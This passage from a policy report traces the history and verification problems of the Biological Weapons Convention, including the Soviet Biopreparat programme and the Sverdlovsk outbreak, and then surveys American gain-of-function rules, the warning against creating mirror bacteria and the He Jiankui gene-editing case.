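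Neither Russia nor the United States has based its opposition mainly on verification. Russia says that no new law is needed and the United States prefers voluntary norms, so a better inspection method would not by itself bring them into a treaty. The seven countries could follow Canada's example and negotiate outside the CCW, where no country would have a veto. The American record on landmines suggests that such a treaty might influence countries that refuse to sign. But its members would be giving up a weapon that Russia kept, and several countries on Russia's border have already left the landmine treaty over the same concern.

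## Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has even weaker checks than the landmine treaty, although it covers a weapon that could kill far more people. Almost every state has joined it. The Soviet Union, which helped write it, spent the next two decades secretly building the largest germ weapons programme in history.

### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

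American scientists had worked on germ weapons since the Second World War. President Richard Nixon ended the programme in November 1969, just as it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile.

Minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019) show Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, presenting a review group with three choices on biological weapons. The broadest was to keep a full capability, including lethal agents, for deterrence and retaliation. Nixon decided to keep only defensive research.

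The military case for the weapons was weak. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, their effect depends on the weather, and they may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, as Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire. Some advisers added that germ weapons were cheap enough for poor countries to copy, so a superpower had little to gain from showing that they worked. Diplomats also wanted a decision. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulties if policy on gas and germ weapons remained unsettled, according to the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

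A treaty therefore required almost nothing of the United States that it had not already decided to do. Downs and his colleagues would consider it easy to comply with. But not all of the American reasons for giving up biological weapons applied to the Soviet Union, and the treaty's drafters could not know how much the Soviet military valued them.

### Why nobody asked for inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons, because talks on gas and germs together were making no progress. British officials accepted that verification in the usual sense was impossible. A weapons laboratory can be small and uses the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory, and every developed country had hundreds of places to hide one. The officials believed they had to choose between an unverified ban and no ban.

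The British draft included one check, a United Nations investigation if a member claimed to have been attacked with germs. Nixon (1969) endorsed the draft's aims but wanted to ensure it included "necessary safeguards". The Soviet Union resisted a separate treaty until March 1971. The text it then worked out with the Americans left out the British arrangement for investigations. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

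A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so it could block any investigation of itself. Many officials thought this arrangement acceptable because they considered biological weapons of so little use that they did not expect anyone to risk much for them. These provisions explain the treaty's low score in Wan and colleagues' ranking.

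### A ban on purposes

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The article does not list forbidden agents, so the same flask of bacteria can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what it is for.

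Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that its main advantage is covering germs and techniques nobody has discovered yet. The chemical weapons convention has a similar rule, but the biological one lacks its lists and fixed quantities, which show inspectors where to begin. Whether an amount is acceptable depends on its purpose, so a gram may be too much in one case while a large vat may be innocent in another.

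The rule also makes defensive research look suspicious. To test a mask or a vaccine, scientists need to know what an attack would be like, and the surest way to find out is to create part of one. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger's order carrying out Nixon's decision, allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs when it was needed to plan defences, and required an annual review of the research programme.

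American officials later interpreted this permission broadly. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant in Nevada from parts bought on the open market. The Pentagon wanted to learn whether terrorists could do the same, and it made only harmless material there. Officials maintained that both projects were defensive and therefore legal. Critics replied that Article I makes no exception for defensive bomblets, and that the United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations. American officials would almost certainly have called similar work in a Russian laboratory a violation.

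### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had run military germ laboratories since the 1920s. In the early 1970s Yury Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, persuaded Soviet leaders that the new genetics could produce better weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed a theory of heredity that rejected genes, and military funding offered a way to catch up.

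In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet government created an organisation called Biopreparat. Publicly, it was a civilian enterprise that made vaccines and other medical products. It did make them, but generals ran it and the defence ministry set its secret tasks. It operated alongside the older military laboratories, the agriculture ministry's institutes and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

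Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the agency employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and that the whole programme employed about 60,000. Some of these employees did only civilian work. Other estimates are similar, but they rely on some of the same witnesses.

Junior staff at Biopreparat could believe that they were making medicines, while those who saw more were told that the work was defensive. Only a small group knew its full purpose. Several large factories made civilian products in peacetime and had orders to switch to weapons if war approached, so a visitor would have found a working factory and no stockpile. Biopreparat was thus secretly violating the treaty and keeping a capacity for breakout. Satellite images could show little except buildings and fences.

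### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The city had a military germ laboratory, Compound 19. Local officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB collected the hospital records.

Reports reached the West through émigrés some months later. In March 1980, during the convention's first review in Geneva, Washington asked Moscow for an explanation. Moscow repeated the story about meat and refused further discussion. The Americans suspected an accident at the laboratory, but they could not visit the city and had no samples. They did not take the case to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto was certain.

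Soviet doctors presented their government's story in the United States in 1988, and several American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up germ weapons. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and people can catch it from meat.

Meselson reached the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. His team interviewed the families of the dead and plotted where each victim had been during working hours. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.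 Bad meat would have caused cases across the city, so the pattern pointed to an airborne release from the laboratory.

### Defectors and an admission

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. The programme had been running for sixteen years, and until then most American and British analysts had believed Biopreparat was mainly civilian.

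The American and British governments raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in the spring of 1990 but kept it private, because they were negotiating large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces with him and did not want to strengthen his opponents. Soviet officials denied everything but agreed to visits. In January 1991 an American and British team toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts filled the time with speeches and evaded questions, but the visitors saw test chambers and production equipment that made little sense for civilian work. They left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth.

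Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme early in 1992 and banned further work that April. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Alibek moved to the United States later that year and described the programme in more detail.

### Why Moscow did it

Many of the people involved said they had believed the Americans were cheating. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. They reasoned that no great power would throw away a working weapon, and they knew from their own experience how easy it was to hide one.

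American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and Cold War historian, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American germ programme, apparently to make the Soviet Union waste money on research. If Garthoff is right, the deception may have helped persuade Moscow to break a treaty that Washington wanted it to keep. But nobody has shown that the reports reached the people who made the decision, and the Soviet programme began before the deception.

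Such a belief would have removed most of Moscow's reason to comply. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a ban that offers a reward of 2 can hold if monitoring catches about 27% of attempts. If Soviet planners saw only a one-in-ten chance that the Americans were complying, they would have valued that reward at 0.2, and even perfect monitoring would not have been enough to make the ban hold.

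There are reasons to doubt that fear of the Americans was the main motive. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology and the generals wanted a new weapon, so neither had much interest in testing the claim that the United States had a secret programme. The Soviet programme also grew fastest after the United States had destroyed its stocks and converted its main production plant to civilian research. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet team that visited American sites, including former weapons plants, and he found them abandoned or plainly civilian. He wrote that the visit convinced him the Americans had no programme, but that officials in Moscow still wanted the team to report that they had one.

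The belief was probably sincere among scientists such as Alibek and convenient for their superiors. It helps explain how the programme recruited willing staff, but it explains less about why the leadership approved it.

### What might have stopped it

Inspectors might have exposed the programme. The 1991 visitors saw through the cover within days, although their hosts had had time to prepare. But Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to ask, and inspectors without his help would have faced hundreds of plausible laboratories. More importantly, the Soviet Union would not have signed a treaty with inspectors in 1972, since it was still refusing them for nuclear tests and missiles. Insisting on them would likely have prevented the treaty, and the Soviet Union would probably have built the same weapons.

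A stronger response to Sverdlovsk had a better chance of affecting the programme, because the accident gave other governments their only public evidence of it before 1989. But they had few penalties left to threaten. By the time the United States asked about the outbreak, it had already cut grain sales and shelved a nuclear treaty over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. It also lacked proof. A team with Meselson's methods could have drawn his map within weeks, but only Moscow could have let it into the city. More pressure might have made the programme more secret without ending it.

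Proving American compliance was the only remedy that did not need Soviet consent. Washington could have invited Soviet scientists to inspect its former weapons sites around 1970, before Biopreparat existed and before thousands of careers depended on it. Alibek's change of mind and his superiors' reaction suggest that some insiders would have believed what they saw but that the institution would have resisted. Early openness, without the double agents, therefore looks like the easiest opportunity the Americans missed, though not one that was likely to succeed.

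A defector exposed the programme, and a new government that had no money and wanted Western help renounced it. The same kind of political change had resolved the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

### Visits that ended in a quarrel

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to settle their remaining doubts by opening sites to one another. They would start with civilian laboratories and factories, where visitors could go anywhere at any time as long as they respected trade secrets. Visits to military sites would follow.

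American and British teams visited several former Biopreparat sites over the next two years. They found far more production capacity than the civilian products required, and their hosts would not discuss the past. When the Russians' turn came, they asked to see private companies. At one American Pfizer plant, they pointed out that the US Army had built it during the Second World War to make germ weapons, and suggested that the plant could be used for that again. This was not fair evidence of a violation, but the Western teams had drawn similar conclusions from old equipment in Russia.

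The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites. Russia wanted strict reciprocity, including access to American laboratories in other countries, and the talks lapsed in the mid-1990s. No foreign team has inspected Russia's three main military germ laboratories, including Compound 19. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

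David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, later wrote that the process had failed. One reason is that the three governments had not agreed on what a visit should establish. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could check the length of a missile stage against a recorded figure, but the biological weapons inspectors had to judge whether a factory was too large for its purpose, and each side judged the other's factories more harshly than its own. American drug companies also remembered the Russian visits when governments proposed a wider inspection system.

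### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. Members would have declared their defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have visited randomly selected sites from these declarations and could have returned to clear up doubtful entries. Any member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a complete draft of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001.

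On 25 July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the United States could not support the draft and that no rewording would fix it.

| American objection | Reply from supporters |
|---|---|
| Inspectors would miss a determined cheat, because illegal work can pass as lawful or move to an undeclared site | No treaty catches every cheat. Visits would make a false story harder to maintain, as they did at the Biopreparat sites |
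| Visits would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets | Hosts could restrict access, as chemical plants already did under the chemical weapons convention |
| The protocol might weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment | The draft left licensing decisions to each government |

The first two objections together amount to the transparency–security trade-off, which put modern biotechnology in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. The United States had more to lose than most members because it had the largest drug industry and defensive programme. The press reports about the bomblet and the Nevada plant appeared six weeks after Mahley spoke.

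False alarms were a serious problem too. Suppose a country has 500 declared laboratories, ten of which do illegal work. Visitors suspect nine of those ten, but also one in ten of the other 490. That makes 58 suspects, 49 of them innocent, so only about one accusation in six would be right. A second round of visits could sort out many of these cases, but in the meantime each one would cause a diplomatic dispute and put a company's name in the headlines.

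The supporters' reply is strongest on deterrence, since even imperfect visits would give a violator more to fear than no visits. Supporters also noted that American negotiators had weakened the draft by pressing to limit the visits, and later rejected it as too weak. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, reached a different conclusion in *House of Cards* (2001). She had asked American industry experts what useful inspections would require, and they thought inspectors would need larger teams and longer stays than the draft allowed. On her evidence, the protocol would not have worked as a means of detection, but a better one was possible.

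The other members could have gone ahead without the United States, as Canada and its partners had done with landmines. They chose not to because a protocol that left out the largest biotechnology industry seemed pointless, and because several of them had reservations that they were happy to let the Americans voice. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

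### Openness and investigation instead

Some governments and specialists have since argued that the convention can work without routine inspection. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that a growing number of experts think true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use. If they are right, spending money on regular visits would achieve little, and it would be better to make honest states easy to recognise and to investigate thoroughly when something goes wrong.

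Annual declarations are the oldest part of this approach. Members have agreed to report on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks since 1987, and on their defence programmes since 1991. Some have also invited foreign experts to tour their laboratories. This openness can reassure neighbours who fear secret research, but it does little against a state that lies. The Soviet Union's declarations in the late 1980s left out its weapons programme. Even now, only a little over half of the members report in a typical year.

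Investigation is a more plausible substitute for inspection. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to examine an alleged chemical or biological attack at any member state's request, without a Security Council vote. These experts might learn a lot. At Sverdlovsk, Meselson's team used hospital notes, interviews and a weather record to establish the source of an outbreak thirteen years later, and genetic analysis has become much more powerful since. But the team got in only because the government had changed. An investigation also starts after people have fallen ill, which is late for any weapon and perhaps too late for one that spreads from person to person.

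Investigators can also help the state that is accused. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was running a germ weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, a charge that Fluegel describes as disinformation. Russia called a special meeting of the convention's members, which reached no agreed finding. It then made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the treaty. Its proposal for an investigation won two votes, its own and China's, with three against and ten abstentions. The charge failed politically, but no independent body tested it, and Russian officials continue to repeat it. Standing inspectors could have answered it with evidence from routine visits.

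A third part of the argument concerns reducing what an attacker could hope to gain. Paxton and Yassif's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* collects proposals for discouraging governments from wanting biological weapons. Faster vaccines and better disease surveillance would lower G in the earlier arithmetic, and would also help against natural epidemics. However, a large vaccine and surveillance programme involves much of the research that arouses suspicion.

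These measures suit governments that do not want germ weapons and mainly need reassurance, and that may describe most governments. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that the weapons have not spread the way many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The record fits that explanation, but it also fits the view of Nixon's advisers that the weapons are not very useful. Voluntary openness would offer little protection against another Biopreparat, and governments would again depend on a defector or an accident to expose it.

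### The American proposal of 2025

For more than two decades after 2001, the United States resisted new talks on verification. Then, on 23 September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

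No plan followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the White House and the State Department published no details, and that the American delegation submitted no working paper when members met that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event called *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the official who two months later accused China of a secret nuclear test. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI. When someone from a campaign group asked how anyone would test such a system, the speakers avoided the question.

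The uses DiNanno listed are reasonable, and software that can read millions of papers, patents and purchase records might well detect a laboratory whose output does not match its equipment. Such a system would extend unilateral monitoring and give inspectors better leads. It would not solve the problem in Article I, because the records of a defensive programme and an offensive one may be nearly the same. A state could also feed it false data, and DiEuliis and her co-authors warn that governments could manipulate AI to obscure activity and undermine trust. "Everyone" would also have to trust a system built by one member, although the members do not trust one another's laboratories.

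Fluegel agreed that AI could not fill the gap alone but thought other governments should treat the speech as a political opening. They have had little chance to act on it. In the 2026 negotiations, the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

### The talks in Geneva

Those negotiations began when the 2022 review conference decided to set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance, verification, scientific advice, transparency and help for poorer countries. Like the talks on autonomous weapons, it decides by consensus.

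The group missed its first target date, the end of 2025. CBW Events found clear agreement at the group's February 2026 session that the next review conference should create a further working group on compliance and verification. Members disagreed about what the new group should discuss. The United States wanted to confine it to the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many developing countries wanted to include the article that promises access to peaceful biology, because they regard export restrictions as a breach of it. Some delegations insisted that only legally binding checks could work, and others wanted to combine them with voluntary ones.

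By the end of the penultimate session, from 17 to 21 August, delegates had at least provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft report, including almost all of the list of topics for the verification talks. The figure overstates progress, because no paragraph is final until the whole report is agreed, and the unsettled parts include the hardest ones. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on transfers of materials and technology as still deeply contested. Iran and Russia had raised objections in the preceding sessions, and the American delegation held out on several points in August.

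The final session opened on 7 December, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He noted that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. A successful report would go to the 2027 review conference, and the next one is not due until 2032. The report would create only a forum for discussing inspectors. In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

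## Mirror life and enhanced pathogens: limits on research itself

A virologist who makes a dangerous virus more contagious to prepare for an epidemic does not break the Biological Weapons Convention, because the convention permits research for peaceful purposes. But the virus could still harm people if it escaped. Some scientists and governments have therefore tried to stop certain experiments whatever their purpose.

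When a ban covers research itself, the likely violator is a laboratory, and its own government can inspect it, cut its funding or prosecute its staff. Violations may also be easier to detect than a secret weapons programme. A weapon can be useful to a military while it stays secret, but scientists gain little reputation from a discovery unless they publish it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would reveal the violation. But there are far more laboratories than states, and an accident in a single laboratory could harm every country.

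### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer. The letter had no legal force, yet nobody is known to have broken the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976.

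The pause was a small burden on the scientists it restrained. The technique was so new that only a few laboratories could use it, and their leaders knew one another and depended on the same funders and journals. Scientists who waited did not fall behind, because their rivals were waiting too, and everyone could expect the work to restart soon. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to a delay, but only weak evidence that they would accept a permanent ban.

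Scientists followed the rules less strictly once they had more to gain from their research. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used biological material that NIH had not yet certified. The journal *Science* exposed the episode that autumn. The team said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

The guidelines are still in force, but in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the current and proposed rules have the same legal basis, since both are conditions of NIH funding and apply only to institutions that receive it.

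### American rules on enhanced pathogens

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new ability. Most of it is harmless. The dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The dispute began when two teams made H5N1 bird flu able to pass through the air between ferrets. Their work led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

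| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Influenza researchers voluntarily pause the H5N1 work for about a year |
| October 2014 | The Obama administration pauses funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | NIH lifts the pause, and health officials begin to review risky proposals one by one |
| May 2024 | The White House publishes broader rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025 |
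| 5 May 2025 | President Trump suspends "dangerous gain-of-function" research and orders a new policy within 120 days |
| July 2026 | The White House releases the policy, almost eleven months late |

The 2014 pause covered some work that the government could not simply stop. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the H5N1 teams, told Greenfieldboyce (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments already in progress.

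The 2024 rules came close to satisfying both those who wanted tighter control and those who worried about obstructing useful research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long been in the first group, graded the rules A minus, and that scientists in the second were also largely optimistic. The 2026 policy has been received less well. Lipsitch thinks agencies could apply it in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

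The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for work on biological agents if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. Earlier American policies relied largely on lists of pathogens, while this one relies on a judgement of risk. Like the general purpose criterion in the weapons treaty, this approach is flexible, but honest researchers will find it harder to tell whether the ban covers their work.

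Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. A new review board considers doubtful proposals and may audit up to 25% of statements that a project raises no concern. After a violation, an institution can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

By the earlier calculation, a 25% chance of getting caught deters a violator only if the penalty is at least three times the gain. Five years without grants would ruin many university departments, so that penalty is probably large enough, provided that auditors can recognise a false statement. For a company that takes no federal money, the penalty is close to zero, and no realistic number of audits would deter it.

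Much of the policy still has to be put into practice. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Projects suspended in 2025 stay suspended until the guidance and the review board are in place.

### What a funding rule misses

The government concedes in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. Universities that receive federal money must report every year on privately funded work of this kind, but institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

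Even at a university with many federal grants, people can disagree about whether federal money paid for an experiment. In 2022 NIH rebuked Boston University for not seeking permission before an experiment that altered the Covid virus, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The university replied that it had funded the experiment itself and that NIH money had only helped develop the tools. The altered virus was less lethal to mice than the original strain, but the researchers could not have been sure of that beforehand.

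Foreign laboratories are harder to oversee. In June 2025, NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight (NIH, 2025). American taxpayers no longer pay for the work, but the laboratories can continue it with other money. NIH also loses the right to ask for their records as a funder, though that right had already proved weak. NIH asked for laboratory notebooks from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had received NIH money through an American organisation, and never got them.

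A foreign government would have similar trouble checking the United States. The policy provides faster review for research critical to national security, and the board may leave sensitive information out of its public reports. A rival already suspicious of American biodefence laboratories would learn little from those reports.

The definition of dangerous research has caused the most trouble so far. After the 2025 order, NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Most of those studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system. The group argued that the researchers were trying to overcome resistance that already exists in nature.

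NIH staff had tried to take projects they thought were safe off the list. The agency's leaders ordered them to restore the full list, and a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* calls the staff's assessment inappropriate. Pausing every doubtful project is defensible if someone then sorts them quickly, but the 40 projects were still suspended more than a year later, according to a September 2026 report on the Chinese site Huxiu. Two rival governments are unlikely to agree on what a rule covers if officials in one agency cannot.

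### Is the research worth the risk?

Supporters argue that these experiments help scientists recognise which natural viruses could start a pandemic, and prepare drugs and vaccines before one does. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, made this case even as he announced the 2014 pause. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) says the new policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society has an interest in funding for microbiology, but its members also know best what the policy would stop.

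Critics accept that the experiments yield knowledge but doubt that the knowledge is worth the risk of an accident. They point out that pathogens have escaped from laboratories before. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, and many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

The two sides' estimates of the danger differ widely. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used past accident rates to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Over 100 laboratory-years, that comes to between 1% and 10%. Ron Fouchier, who led the other H5N1 team, replied that his laboratory's precautions reduced the risk to less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Fouchier's figure holds only if every safeguard works almost perfectly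 and independently of the others, which is hard to believe of any workplace. The higher estimate may overstate the risk because it applies average accident rates to laboratories that may be much safer than average.

The benefits are even harder to estimate, because nobody can say which vaccine would have come later without a particular experiment. A sensible rule would therefore depend on whether safer work could answer the same question. By that test, the ban looks too broad for many of the tuberculosis studies, since the disease already kills over a million people a year and the work is unlikely to make it worse. The argument for a ban is much stronger where scientists would create a pandemic threat that does not exist in nature.

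### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror life would consist of organisms built entirely from the opposite forms. It does not exist and could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build it.

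In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural bacteria. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape most of them, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment as an invasive species. Most antibiotics would not work on it. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the ability to make them is at least a decade away.

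Some of the scientists who signed the warning had spent years working towards mirror bacteria, as two of them write in Think Global Health. The warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own projects. It called for a halt but had no legal force. Axios had to correct its first report on this point in *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024).

Support has grown since. Germany's official committee on biological safety examined the analysis and backed its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that mirror life could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group that is drafting recommendations for governments. One of the group's four chairs leads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.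 The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous research and denies it federal money. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against creating them.

Some scientists think the warning went too far. David Perrin, a chemist, told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that it included too little about how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and how many drugs might help. *Biological risk from the mirror world* takes the threat seriously but describes it as a prediction and acknowledges that the danger could prove much smaller.

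Scientists cannot settle this by testing a mirror bacterium, because making one is the danger. They can study how the immune system reacts to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. These studies have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger some immune responses. This finding supports the warning but does not prove that a whole mirror organism would thrive. Given how bad the outcome could be, Perrin's doubts justify more research on mirror molecules, but not building the organism.

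A more practical disagreement is over where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and WHO does not consider them a concern. Somewhere between a single molecule and a living cell, the work becomes dangerous. Some scientists would forbid a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that builds proteins in a cell. A ban that early leaves a wide margin of safety but gives up a possible tool for making medicines. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science foundation, argued in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping framework. Scharre's finding that clear rules work better than complicated ones supports Escher's position.

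### Why restraint may be easier here

Nobody has a mirror organism yet, so a ban would not require anyone to give one up. No army has planned around one, and no company sells one. WHO sees few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. Mirror bacteria might be used to produce mirror molecules, but chemists could probably make enough without them.

Mirror life also appears to have little military value. An attacker could not control where a mirror bacterium spread, and its own people would be as vulnerable as the enemy's. The attacker might develop a vaccine in secret, but WHO thinks that protecting every affected species and the environment would probably be impossible, so the attacker could still lose its crops and livestock. If a rival built mirror bacteria, a state would still have no reason to build its own, so the ban does not depend on reciprocity. Downs and his colleagues called this kind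 of agreement easy to keep.

That reasoning applies only to a government that weighs its own losses. The Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon even though the disease spreads from person to person, and a terrorist group might welcome a weapon that nobody could control. A scientist might simply want to be the first to make a mirror organism. The UN advisers, quoted by BBC Science Focus, expect progress to lower the cost and increase "the range of actors who might attempt" to make one.

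The number of capable laboratories matters because a single breach could be enough to cause the harm a ban is meant to prevent. If ten laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each had a 1% chance of trying over a decade, the chance that at least one tried would be about 10%. With 100 laboratories, it would be 63%. The one that went ahead would probably be the one that most underestimated the danger, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues named the unilateralist's curse. Mirror life is therefore easy to ban now, but the ban could become very hard to maintain once many people can break it.

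### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Most of his field considered this off limits. A UNESCO panel had called for a halt to such editing three years earlier, as Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015) reports. Chinese guidelines also forbade it but set no penalties.

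The case came to light because He Jiankui wanted recognition. He had entered the trial in a public Chinese registry, where a journalist from *MIT Technology Review* found it, and had prepared videos and a conference talk. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans for months. At least one, a Nobel prizewinner, objected to him in private, but none stopped him or made the project public.

An international norm had helped make the experiment a scandal, but only a national government could imprison anyone for it. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

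This is encouraging for a ban on research that scientists do for fame, but less so for mirror life, because the world learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. A scientist who announced a living mirror bacterium would also be easy to identify and punish, but only after the organism existed.

### How others might notice

| Sign of a violation | Most useful against | Main weakness | Effect of cheaper research and AI |
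|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Scientists who want credit | Comes after the experiment | Software can search far more papers, but people with no career in science need not publish |
| Funding records | University laboratories | Misses private money and false descriptions | A cheap project may not need a grant |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Anyone who has to buy it | Depends on every supplier checking | Machines that print DNA move production into the laboratory |
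| Colleagues | Projects with many staff | People may stay silent, as in He's case | Projects need fewer people |

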